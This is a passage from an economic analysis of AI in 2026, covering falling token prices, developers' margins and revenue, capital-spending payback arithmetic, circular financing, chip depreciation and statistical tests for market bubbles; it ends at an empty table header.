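The month effects show that the price of a model of fixed capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates a fall of 71% a year, using a similar equation that gives more weight to heavily used models and also adjusts for features such as speed.

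| What the study follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% (13-fold) |
| Token price at fixed capability, weighted by use (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 71% |
| Token price at fixed capability, unweighted (Zhu) | 40% |
| Average price that buyers paid per token (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 17% |
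| Token price of the same models over time (Zhu) | 7% |

The figure in the bottom row is so low because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model in that period and instead released better models at similar prices. Buyers moved to the better models, so the average price they paid fell by only 17% a year. This is much less alarming for investors than a 13-fold drop, because it means customers took most of the improvement as better AI rather than lower bills.

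Roodman and Bye get a much higher figure partly because they follow the cheapest model at any moment, while Zhu averages cheap and expensive ones. Their measure also includes changes in how many tokens a model needs. But their figure may be too high if small, cheap models do better on tests than on ordinary work. Of the nine main benchmarks Zhu could check, six showed signs that developers might have trained models on the questions. Without those six, the estimated fall in token prices shrinks to 29% to 32% a year, depending on the statistical method.

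Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This result is weak evidence against Roodman and Bye, because Zhu had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to all earlier months and had those counts for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data.

### Cuts and rises in 2026

Zhu found no fall in token prices at fixed capability between January and July 2026. Large cuts began just as that period ended. Woolf dates the biggest to 30 July, when OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its small model, by 80% (*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, 2026). In June, Sol, the top model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. By the end of September, its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $2 and $10, and Woolf judged it about as good as Astra.

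The best model can become more expensive even while any given level of ability becomes cheaper. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June at $10 and $50, twice the price of Opus 5, and OpenAI charged the same for Astra in September. Anthropic cut the price to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2 in November, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. But *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*, oaoage's Japanese list of price changes, recorded in late November that Google would double the price of its two Gemini 4 models on 1 December, from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20.

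Headline prices also leave out the large discount that developers give on text their computers have already processed and stored. The discount matters because an agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. In September, Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text by 75% for Fable 5.1 without changing its headline prices. Woolf says that rereading stored text makes up 96–99% of token spending in coding, so such a cut would reduce a programmer's bill by more than 70%. In Astra's physics calculations, stored text made up 90% of the tokens but only about 29% of the cost, so the same cut would have reduced the cost by about a fifth.

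### What people charge

Some tasks cost far less when done by machines than by people. OpenAI began selling access to its speech-recognition model Whisper in March 2023 at 0.6 cents a minute, when human transcribers typically charged a dollar or more. *Better Call GPT* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), written by employees of a legal software company, estimated that language models could review contracts for 99.97% less than lawyers. Yet according to Thomson Reuters, American law firms raised their rates by more than 6% that year. Clients still wanted lawyers to advise them, negotiate for them and take responsibility for the work.

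In customer support, some companies charge per completed task. In 2023, Intercom began charging $0.99 for each customer query its AI resolved, and in 2024 Salesforce launched its support agent at $2 a conversation. These prices are easier than token prices to compare with the cost of human staff, though the seller decides what counts as resolved.

The best evidence on prices and volumes together comes from online freelance markets. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers in occupations that AI could affect with other freelancers on the same platform. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in writing-related work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. After image generators appeared, illustrators and designers got 3.7% fewer jobs and earned 9.4% less. Earnings per job therefore fell by roughly 3% for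 writing and 6% for images, either because rates fell or because the jobs got smaller.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that in the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, advertisements for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to jobs that AI could not easily do. Advertisements for image work fell by 17% after image generators appeared. But the remaining jobs were more complex and paid slightly more. Clients had probably stopped hiring people for the simplest work, which raised the average price of what was left.

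The early evidence on contract programming is contradictory. Demirci and colleagues found fewer advertisements for it, but *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) found that web developers on another platform got more work after ChatGPT's release, while translators got less. These studies mostly cover 2022 and 2023, before agents could finish long programming tasks, so the effects in 2026 could be much larger.

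Official price indexes are likely to show changes in the price of cognitive work late, because statisticians usually track the price of the same service over time. If a client replaces a translator with a machine but the translator's rate stays the same, the index won't show the change. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found in US national accounts data that industries that use more AI charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This is only a correlation, and early adopters may have been cutting prices anyway.

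Forecasters should therefore follow the price of a finished job, whether people, machines or both do it. Suppose a company used to pay a translator $100 for 1,000 words, and now pays the same translator $40 to correct a machine draft that costs almost nothing. The translator's hourly rate may be unchanged, but the job costs 60% less. The volume of translation matters too. If it triples, total spending on translation rises by 20% despite the lower price.

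### Why a price falls

A falling token price may mean that AI has become cheaper to run, that competition has forced the seller to accept less profit, or that the seller is losing money on each sale to win customers. These explanations have very different consequences for investors.

Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on the computing to produce them. Its gross margin, the share of the price left after that cost, is 60%. The price then falls to $3, and customers use five times as many tokens.

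| Why the price fell | New cost per million tokens | Gross margin | Gross profit, compared with $6 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI became cheaper to run | $1.20 | 60% | $9 |
| Rivals forced the price down | $2.40 | 20% | $3 |
| The developer sells below cost | $4.00 | −33% | −$5 |

Price and volume are the same in every row. Customers spend 50% more and get five times as much work, so a study of usage would find the same boom in every row, and only the margin shows whether the developer's investors gain from it.

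Costs have fallen. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in its raw computing power, because newer hardware is better suited to this work. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing power to run than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. But if Roodman and Bye are right about a 13-fold fall and algorithms account for a 3-fold fall, the remaining factor of 4.3 must have another explanation, which could be cheaper computing, thinner margins or models that do unusually well on tests.

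### Open-weight competition

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and any company with suitable chips can sell access to it, so competition should push the price towards the cost of running the model. That price is therefore a rough guide to what a closed model of similar size costs to run, provided the companies selling access to the open-weight model aren't losing money on it.

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Flash at $0.14 per million tokens of input and $0.28 per million of output. OpenAI's Luna came out in June at $1 and $6. Woolf argues that competitors like DeepSeek pushed OpenAI to cut Luna's price by 80% a month later, and cites an OpenAI chart on which Luna at its old price would have been worse value than another DeepSeek model. Switching between models is easy because a programmer may only have to change one setting.

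Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because those developers' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. That is a good reason to expect the developers to keep their customers but a weaker reason to expect them to keep their profits, because a developer that matches every price cut can hold its market share and still lose most of its margin.

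The possibility of switching can hold prices down even if few customers switch, so market shares could understate the pressure on prices. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI chose open models in March 2026, and the figure for businesses was similar. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. But open models' share has grown a lot on services that let skilled users choose between many models, which Carollo and colleagues suggest may be an early sign of wider adoption.

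### Selling below cost

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that developers with spare capacity sell AI for less than it costs to run in order to gain market share. The paper does not measure developers' costs, and spare capacity seems unlikely to explain any below-cost pricing in late 2026, when Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. A company could still sell below cost while chips are scarce if it expects to raise prices once customers depend on it.

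AI subscriptions can cost far less than the same work at list prices. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that turns mathematics into computer-checkable proofs. It cost less than $5 a problem on a flat-rate subscription, against about $29 at list prices. Chandra and colleagues paid $180 for a subscription to run GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, for work that would have cost $683 at list prices. These discounts don't prove that providers are selling below cost, because list prices may include a large profit and people who barely use their subscriptions help to pay for those who use them heavily.

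How developers price a model after it has attracted customers would be better evidence. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* identifies two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developers raised a low launch price once many people were using them. Google's planned increases would fit this pattern, but they would also fit a shortage of chips. A price rise would have to come with a change in margins to distinguish between the two explanations.

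Margins are hard to observe while developers are private. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but developers also use computing for research and training, so that figure doesn't give a gross margin. If Anthropic goes ahead with its share sale, it will have to publish regular accounts. Even then, companies can differ in whether they count computing for free users as a cost of sales or as marketing, and the choice could change the reported margin substantially.

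Token volumes also need careful interpretation. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models, showing that the average cost per token fell by 57% between April and the autumn of 2026 while total spending rose. Vercel's customers must therefore have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens, but they may not have completed 2.3 times as many tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that harder tasks often need more steps, so token counts rise when customers give agents harder work, as well as when agents produce unnecessary text.

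### Dearer memory chips and software

While token prices fell, some related prices rose. Carollo and colleagues report that the prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs surged because demand outstripped production. Software prices also rose, perhaps partly because companies added AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise overall American inflation. The Federal Reserve staff did most of this analysis in June 2026, before the summer's price cuts.

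Like rising investment, rising memory prices are weak evidence about whether AI will be transformative. But they do affect developers' margins, because running large models requires a lot of fast memory. A developer that pays more for memory and charges less for tokens must either use its hardware more efficiently or accept less profit.

Software prices are more surprising, since AI now writes so much code. Sellers may have kept the savings, or software may have improved in ways the statistics don't fully account for. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks the prices of the same software products over time for its consumer price index, without a statistical adjustment for quality. If a subscription goes up by 10% and now includes an assistant that does twice as much work, the index could record a 10% rise even though the customer is better off. The price of software also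 covers sales, support and profit as well as writing code. Rising software prices in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that AI has failed to make programming cheaper. Prices that were still rising in 2029, after adjusting for quality, would be better evidence.

### Combinations that would count

| Cost per completed task | Number of tasks bought | Developers' gross margins | Transformative? | AI developers overpriced? |
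|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Multiplies | Hold steady | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| Falls | Multiplies | Shrink | Evidence for | Evidence for |
| Falls | Barely grows | Shrink | Evidence against | Evidence for |
| Rises | Keeps growing | Rise | Weak evidence for | Evidence against |
| Rises | Shrinks | Rise from below zero | Evidence against | Evidence for |

If prices rise and customers keep buying more, AI was probably worth more to them than they had been paying. If customers leave when developers stop selling below cost, the earlier boom in usage depended on investors' money.

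A forecaster could track the prices of translation, transcription, illustration, customer support, legal review and contract programming. The test would be whether, by the end of 2028, the price of a finished job of professional quality has fallen at least 70% from its 2026 level in at least three of these services, with buyers ordering at least twice as much of each of those three. One might give this a probability of 0.45 if AI is transformative and 0.15 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who starts at 40% would move to 67% if it happened and to about 30% if it didn't. The ratio is only 3 because these services make up a small part of the economy, and AI could make them very cheap without doing much for construction or nursing.

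Gross margins need a separate forecast. The probability that margins at two leading developers are below 30% in 2028 might be 0.5 if investors overpaid for those developers in 2026 and 0.15 if they didn't, a likelihood ratio of 3.3. The forecast should count serving free users as a cost of revenue, so that a developer can't raise its margin by moving that cost to its marketing budget.

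## AI revenue, investment and share prices

Gross margins show whether AI developers make money on what they sell, but not whether the whole industry will earn back what it has spent on chips and data centres. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the income needed to do that.

### The payback calculation

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, of Goldman Sachs, 2026) estimates that AI capital expenditure will be $765 billion in 2026. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power supply. Lee and Greenbaum started from forecasts of Nvidia's sales and added the cost of housing and powering those chips.

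If an asset costs *K* and lasts *n* years, investors earn a yearly return of *r* when it produces this much cash each year:

cash per year = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

To earn a 10% annual return, $765 billion of assets must produce about $202 billion a year if they last five years, or $308 billion if they last three. These figures are the cash left after running costs, such as electricity and staff, but before capital costs, such as depreciation and interest. The revenue required is this cash divided by the share of revenue left after running costs.

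| Margin before capital costs | Revenue needed per year, five-year life | Revenue needed per year, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $288 billion | $439 billion |
| 50% | $404 billion | $615 billion |
| 30% | $673 billion | $1,025 billion |

Only payments by final customers should count towards this revenue. Suppose a programmer pays $100 for a coding assistant. The seller pays $70 to a model developer, which pays $40 to a cloud provider. After paying for electricity and staff, the cloud provider has $30 left for its chips. The three companies report $210 of revenue in total, but the programmer paid only $100. Since $30 of the $100 is available to pay for equipment, the margin to use in the table is 30%.

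In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. Exponential View estimates 2026 revenue for all generative AI at $175 billion. In the table's middle row, the required revenue is 2.3 times that estimate if the assets last five years, and 3.5 times if they last three.

That gap doesn't prove that companies have overinvested, because equipment ordered in 2026 will mostly be used in later years. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing at their third-quarter pace of about 47% a quarter, their combined revenue would reach an annual rate of $404 billion in less than a year. At 10% a quarter, that would take about three and a half years, by which time chips with a three-year life would be worn out or obsolete.

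But current revenue should already be paying for earlier equipment. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, which leaves about $800 billion for the years before 2026. By the same formula, with a five-year life, those assets should produce about $211 billion of cash a year, which is more than the $175 billion of current revenue. Some of the difference arises because companies such as Meta and Google also use AI chips to improve their advertising and search, and they report the extra income as advertising revenue. Outsiders can't tell how much of that revenue AI produced.

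The calculation also treats buildings as if they wore out as fast as chips. Lee and Greenbaum assume that a chip and its share of a server cost $80,500 and draw 3 kilowatts. On their other assumptions, housing that chip costs about $45,000 and supplying its power about $9,000, so roughly 60% of the money goes on computing equipment. Azhar and Warren put the share for short-lived assets at only a third. If the other 40% lasts 20 years, the cash required falls from $202 billion to $157 billion with five-year chips, and from $308 billion to about $220 billion with three-year chips. Twenty years may be too optimistic, though. Lee and Greenbaum note that some data centres designed less than two years ago may not suit the next generation of chips.

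### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's accounts are now public. In November it raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest stock-market debut ever, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and investor documents.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
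| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed the loss to $5 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power reserved years ahead, and $2 billion of charges for matching its employees'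 charitable donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Anthropic's net loss is far larger than its operating loss because most of it reflects the rising value of the company's shares, not the performance of its business. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that could be exchanged for its shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

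金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's, says OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Including $2.6 billion of stock-based compensation, the third-quarter loss was $13.5 billion. Revenue grew faster than the adjusted loss, so that loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

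OpenAI's growth then stalled. At the end of November, its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own expectations. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes this partly to the new model's poor reception. OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese report, says this is 80% more than the company forecast at the start of the year, and that OpenAI expects to use another $40 billion in 2027. Forlini's source says OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it could continue at that rate for about three years.

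Two months of flat revenue at one company are weak evidence about overall demand for AI, since customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google. The pause could also be hard to see in quarterly figures. If OpenAI's annualised revenue stays at $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, its revenue for the quarter will be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third, even though annualised revenue had stopped growing by October.

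In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026. Todd wondered whether Anthropic would maintain its faster growth after overtaking OpenAI. It did not do so in the third quarter, when the two companies' combined growth fell back to about 4.7-fold a year.

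### The $20 billion counting difference

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. The true figure was $50 billion, and the extra $20 billion came from counting sales through partners the way Anthropic does (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. If the provider keeps $20 and running the model costs $40, the developer makes $40 either way, but its margin is 40% under Anthropic's method and 50% under OpenAI's. American accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the sale.

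If the same 7-to-5 ratio applied to the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would rise from $10 billion to $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from 70% to about 20%. The payback calculation should use the full $100 the customer paid, without adding the cloud provider's $20 again. Forecasters of AI revenue in 2028 have to specify which method they use, because a company could otherwise gain 40% by changing its accounting.

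### Nvidia and the cloud companies

Equipment suppliers take in far more money than model developers. Wang and Chen cite quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion for Nvidia in early 2026, including $75.2 billion from data centres. That total is about three times the combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nvidia's results are strong evidence that its customers, mainly the big cloud companies, are spending, but weak evidence that the spending will pay off. In August, analysts expected the American cloud companies' capital expenditure to total $794 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI. Goldman Sachs arrived at $1 trillion worldwide by subtracting what those companies had spent in 2022, before the boom, and adding private and foreign companies. It also left out leases where it could, to avoid counting the same hardware twice. Using the $1 trillion total would raise every figure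 in the payback table by about 31%.

Goldman Sachs expects American AI investment to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, and notes that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2–5%. That comparison is only mildly reassuring, because many investors lost money in earlier booms such as railways and telecoms. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (December 2025) also noted that analysts had consistently underestimated AI spending.

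Shareholders no longer welcome all of this spending. Vellante (2026), in *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?*, reported that the Nasdaq was down almost 1,000 points in one day at the end of October, after the cloud companies announced their results. He blamed disappointing advertising revenue at Google, and heavy capital expenditure and negative cash flow at Amazon's cloud business, although cloud sales were growing strongly.

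### When a supplier funds its customer

Circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in a model developer. The developer spends the $10 billion on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. (A 75% gross margin is about what Nvidia earns on its data-centre chips.) The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit. Its cash has fallen by $2.5 billion, and it owns shares it values at $10 billion.

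In effect, the chip maker has swapped chips that cost $2.5 billion for a stake in the developer, its customer. That may be a good deal if the developer earns plenty from its own customers. If it doesn't, the chip maker has to write off the shares, and its future sales fall. Meanwhile, investors who value the chip maker at 30 times its profits may have added more than $200 billion to its market value because of a sale that the chip maker funded.

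An analyst can measure final demand by treating the chip maker, the cloud provider and the developer as one company and ignoring their sales to each other. If users pay the developer $6 billion, the combined company has earned $6 billion, regardless of the revenue each member reports. The analyst should then subtract purchases by start-ups that are themselves spending investors' money, although outsiders can rarely see how large those purchases are.

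A simpler check is to divide a developer's revenue by its total operating costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Revenue therefore covered only 38% of costs, and investors or earlier savings had to cover the rest, including much of what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power and a major shareholder. Those payments made up close to half of OpenAI's costs. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue covered about 43% of costs at OpenAI and 97% at Anthropic.

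Anthropic also has suppliers among its owners. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of its shares as "primarily strategic business partners". Anthropic is due to pay one investor, Google, about $121 billion for cloud services. But Anthropic's customers cover nearly all its current costs, so most of the money it pays Google comes from them rather than from investors.

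Its revenue is also fairly widely spread. Sacra, a research firm, reports that the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that all other customers provided 79% in the third quarter. Even if all five were suppliers or investors, at least $13 billion of that quarter's revenue would have come from other customers. Some of those customers are probably start-ups funded by investors, so $13 billion is an upper limit on their contribution to final demand.

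### Borrowing and commitments

In December 2025, Goldman Sachs noted that investors had moved away from AI infrastructure companies that borrowed to fund capital expenditure while growth in their operating earnings was under pressure.

Debt matters because the borrower owes the same amount whatever the equipment earns. If a company buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion of loans, a 20% fall in the chips' value wipes out its stake, and any further fall threatens its lenders. Long loans against short-lived equipment are especially risky, because a company that repays a loan evenly over ten years still owes half of it when chips that last five years wear out. A cloud company that buys chips out of its profits can lose just as much on them, but the loss doesn't fall on lenders.

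Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, and these obligations resemble debt. The total is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. AP reports that $70 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than that annualized revenue. The company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, before the money from its share sale, so it can pay for the next year even if growth stops, but it can't meet such large commitments for long without far more revenue.

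This also exposes its suppliers. On 4 December, after news of OpenAI's flat revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12%. Nvidia's chief executive had a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so OpenAI's news was probably not the only cause.

### How long chips stay useful

Companies generally expect AI chips to last four to six years and spread the cost over that period in their accounts. Lee and Greenbaum describe a $50,000 chip that a company writes down by $10,000 a year for five years. If the chip stops being worth running after three years, the company still has $20,000 on its books that it must eventually record as a loss. Changing the assumed life from four years to six would cut the yearly charge from $12,500 to $8,333 and raise reported profits, although the chip would earn nothing extra.

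Rental prices are a check on these assumptions because customers won't pay much for an obsolete chip. In spring 2026, Lee and Greenbaum thought rents for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which came out in 2020 and 2022, were high enough to imply useful lives of at least five or six years. Todd put the rent of an H100 at about $2 an hour. The price of computing power had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but it had just risen by 30% in four months.

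High rents may only mean that chips are scarce. Lee and Greenbaum allow for this, and the $5 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term computing power suggests that the scarcity continued into the autumn. The best test will come when new data centres relieve the shortage. If an H100 still rents for a good price when customers can easily get newer chips, it is reasonable to assume a useful life of six years or more.

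The payback calculation assumed that equipment earns the same amount every year. If its earnings instead fall by 30% a year, $765 billion of equipment with a five-year life must produce about $342 billion of cash in its first year to return 10%, and only $82 billion in its fifth. Because most of the cash must come early, equipment bought in 2026 should give a good idea of its lifetime return by the end of 2028, well before its accounting life ends.

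Rental income also depends on utilisation, the share of the time that chips are working for paying customers. A $50,000 chip needs to earn about $13,200 a year after running costs to return 10% a year over five years. If running costs are $3,000 a year, its owner must charge about $2.05 an hour at 90% utilisation, or $3.08 at 60%.

Vellante recommends watching productive utilisation by businesses, because a chip can be busy without producing anything that customers value enough to keep buying. He thinks the danger is greatest if the supply of computing power catches up before businesses find profitable uses for it, and considers 2029 the riskiest year. No company publishes productive utilisation, so readers will have to infer it from whether customers renew their contracts and spend more of their own money.

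### Tests that use only prices

Statistical tests for bubbles need no forecasts of earnings. One family of tests looks for explosive growth. It fits an equation to a series of prices:

price this month = constant + *ρ* × price last month + random change

If *ρ* is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to speed up. If *ρ* is greater than 1, each rise tends to lead to a larger one, as in the rational bubble described earlier. The SADF (supremum augmented Dickey–Fuller) test estimates *ρ* on the first few years of data, re-estimates it as each month is added, and keeps the strongest sign of explosive growth. The generalised version, GSADF, also varies the starting month, because an early bubble that has burst can otherwise hide a later one.

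*Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2011) used the SADF test to date the start of the dot-com exuberance to mid-1995, when the Nasdaq index was at about 930. The index peaked above 5,000 in March 2000 and bottomed out at about 1,110 in October 2002. The test correctly detected an unusual boom, but investors who sold at the first sign of it would have got a lower price than those who sold at the bottom of the crash.

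Prices can also grow explosively without a bubble. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so its fundamental value may have grown explosively too. Analysts can reduce this problem by testing the ratio of price to dividends or earnings, but many young AI companies have neither. Wang and Chen suggest measuring the gap between the logarithm of the price and the logarithm of an estimated fundamental value. A gap that keeps growing while revenue disappoints would be more worrying than fast-rising prices alone, but estimating fundamental value requires the earnings forecasts that price tests were meant to avoid.

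The log-periodic power law attempts to predict when a boom will end. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette (2000), in *Crashes as Critical Points*, developed it from the physics of systems that suddenly change state. It describes the price before a crash at time *t_c* as:

log(price) = *A* + *B*(*t_c* − *t*)^*m* + *C*(*t_c* − *t*)^*m* × cos(*ω* log(*t_c* − *t*) − *φ*)

With *B* negative and *m* between 0 and 1, the second term makes the price grow faster and faster as *t_c* approaches, as happens when buyers copy one another. The cosine adds swings that become more frequent. If *ω* is about 9, for example, each interval between peaks is half as long as the one before, so peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before the crash. The equation has seven adjustable numbers, which lets it fit many price series that never crash. A prediction from it deserves little weight unless the forecaster published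 it beforehand and has also published all their failed predictions.

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. The chance of such a crash was about 20% after a rise of 50% and about 80% after a rise of 150%.

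Average returns after these booms were not unusually low, because the industries that didn't crash often kept rising. So a doubling in AI share prices would suggest a much higher risk of a crash, but would not by itself be a good reason to sell. The sample is also small. With 21 crashes in 40 cases, the true rate could easily be between about 37% and 68%, and several of the booms happened at the same time for the same reasons.

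### Could a rise and fall be rational?

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argue that a successful technology can produce what looks like a bubble even if investors make no mistakes. At first, only a few small companies use the technology, and uncertainty about how productive it is can raise share prices. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $1 per share next year and investors want a return of 10%. If they know the dividend will grow by 5% a year, each share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or $20. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, each share is worth the average of $12.50 and $50, which is $31.25. Average growth is 5% in both cases, but the chance of 8% growth adds more value than the chance of 2% growth removes.

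While the technology is a small part of the economy, investors can protect themselves by owning many other companies. If it succeeds and spreads, its risks affect the whole economy, so owning other companies protects them less. Investors then demand a higher return for holding the shares, which lowers their price. Suppose shares with an expected dividend of $5, growing by 4% a year, are worth $125 when investors want an 8% return. If good news about the technology raises the expected dividend to $5.50 but investors now want 11%, the shares are worth only about $79, a fall of 37%.

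The pattern is visible only in hindsight. Investors didn't know beforehand that the technology would spread, and technologies that failed never became important enough for historians to study their share prices. Pástor and Veronesi found support for their model in the spread of American railways before 1861 and of the internet from 1992 to 2005. The model produces the largest rises and falls in share prices when a technology is very uncertain and people adopt it quickly, as they are doing with AI.

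One objection is that some dot-com prices were irrational whatever investors believed about the future. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes how 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public in March 2000 and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders. Each 3Com share would bring its owner about one and a half Palm shares, which were together worth about $145 at the end of Palm's first day of trading. Yet a 3Com share cost only about $82. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business, was worth less than nothing. No uncertainty about the internet or change in required returns could justify that, and investors who noticed the mistake found it hard to borrow Palm shares to bet against them.

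In Pástor and Veronesi's model, nobody can predict the fall in advance, but Greenwood and colleagues found that crashes were more likely after booms with accelerating prices, high volatility and many new share issues. The return that investors demand is also hard to measure, so a defender of rational markets can explain almost any fall by assuming that this return rose. The model does make one testable prediction, that AI shares should move more closely with the whole economy as AI spreads. If they crash without first doing so, overpricing will be the more likely explanation.

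Pástor and Veronesi's argument probably explains part of the dot-com boom, but not all of it. It is another reason to treat a crash as weak evidence that the technology has failed.

### What today's share prices require

By early December 2026, Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their initial price, valuing the company at about $2.2 trillion. Investors who want a 10% annual return and receive no dividends need it to be worth about $3.5 trillion by the end of 2031. If the market then values it at 25 times its annual profit, that profit must be about $140 billion. With a net margin of 30%, that requires annual revenue of about $467 billion, nearly seven times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

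To justify its valuation, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 47% a year for five years. It grew by that much in the third quarter alone, so the valuation is not absurd, but it leaves little room for a price war that reduces margins. At a margin of 10% instead of 30%, Anthropic would need $1.4 trillion of revenue, about twice what the largest companies in the world took in during 2025. OpenAI's finances would have to change more to justify its valuation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its losses still exceed its revenue.

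### Readings that bear on overvaluation

One might assign these probabilities to some unwelcome news for investors:

| Result by the end of 2028 | If investors overpaid in 2026 | If they didn't | If AI is transformative | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
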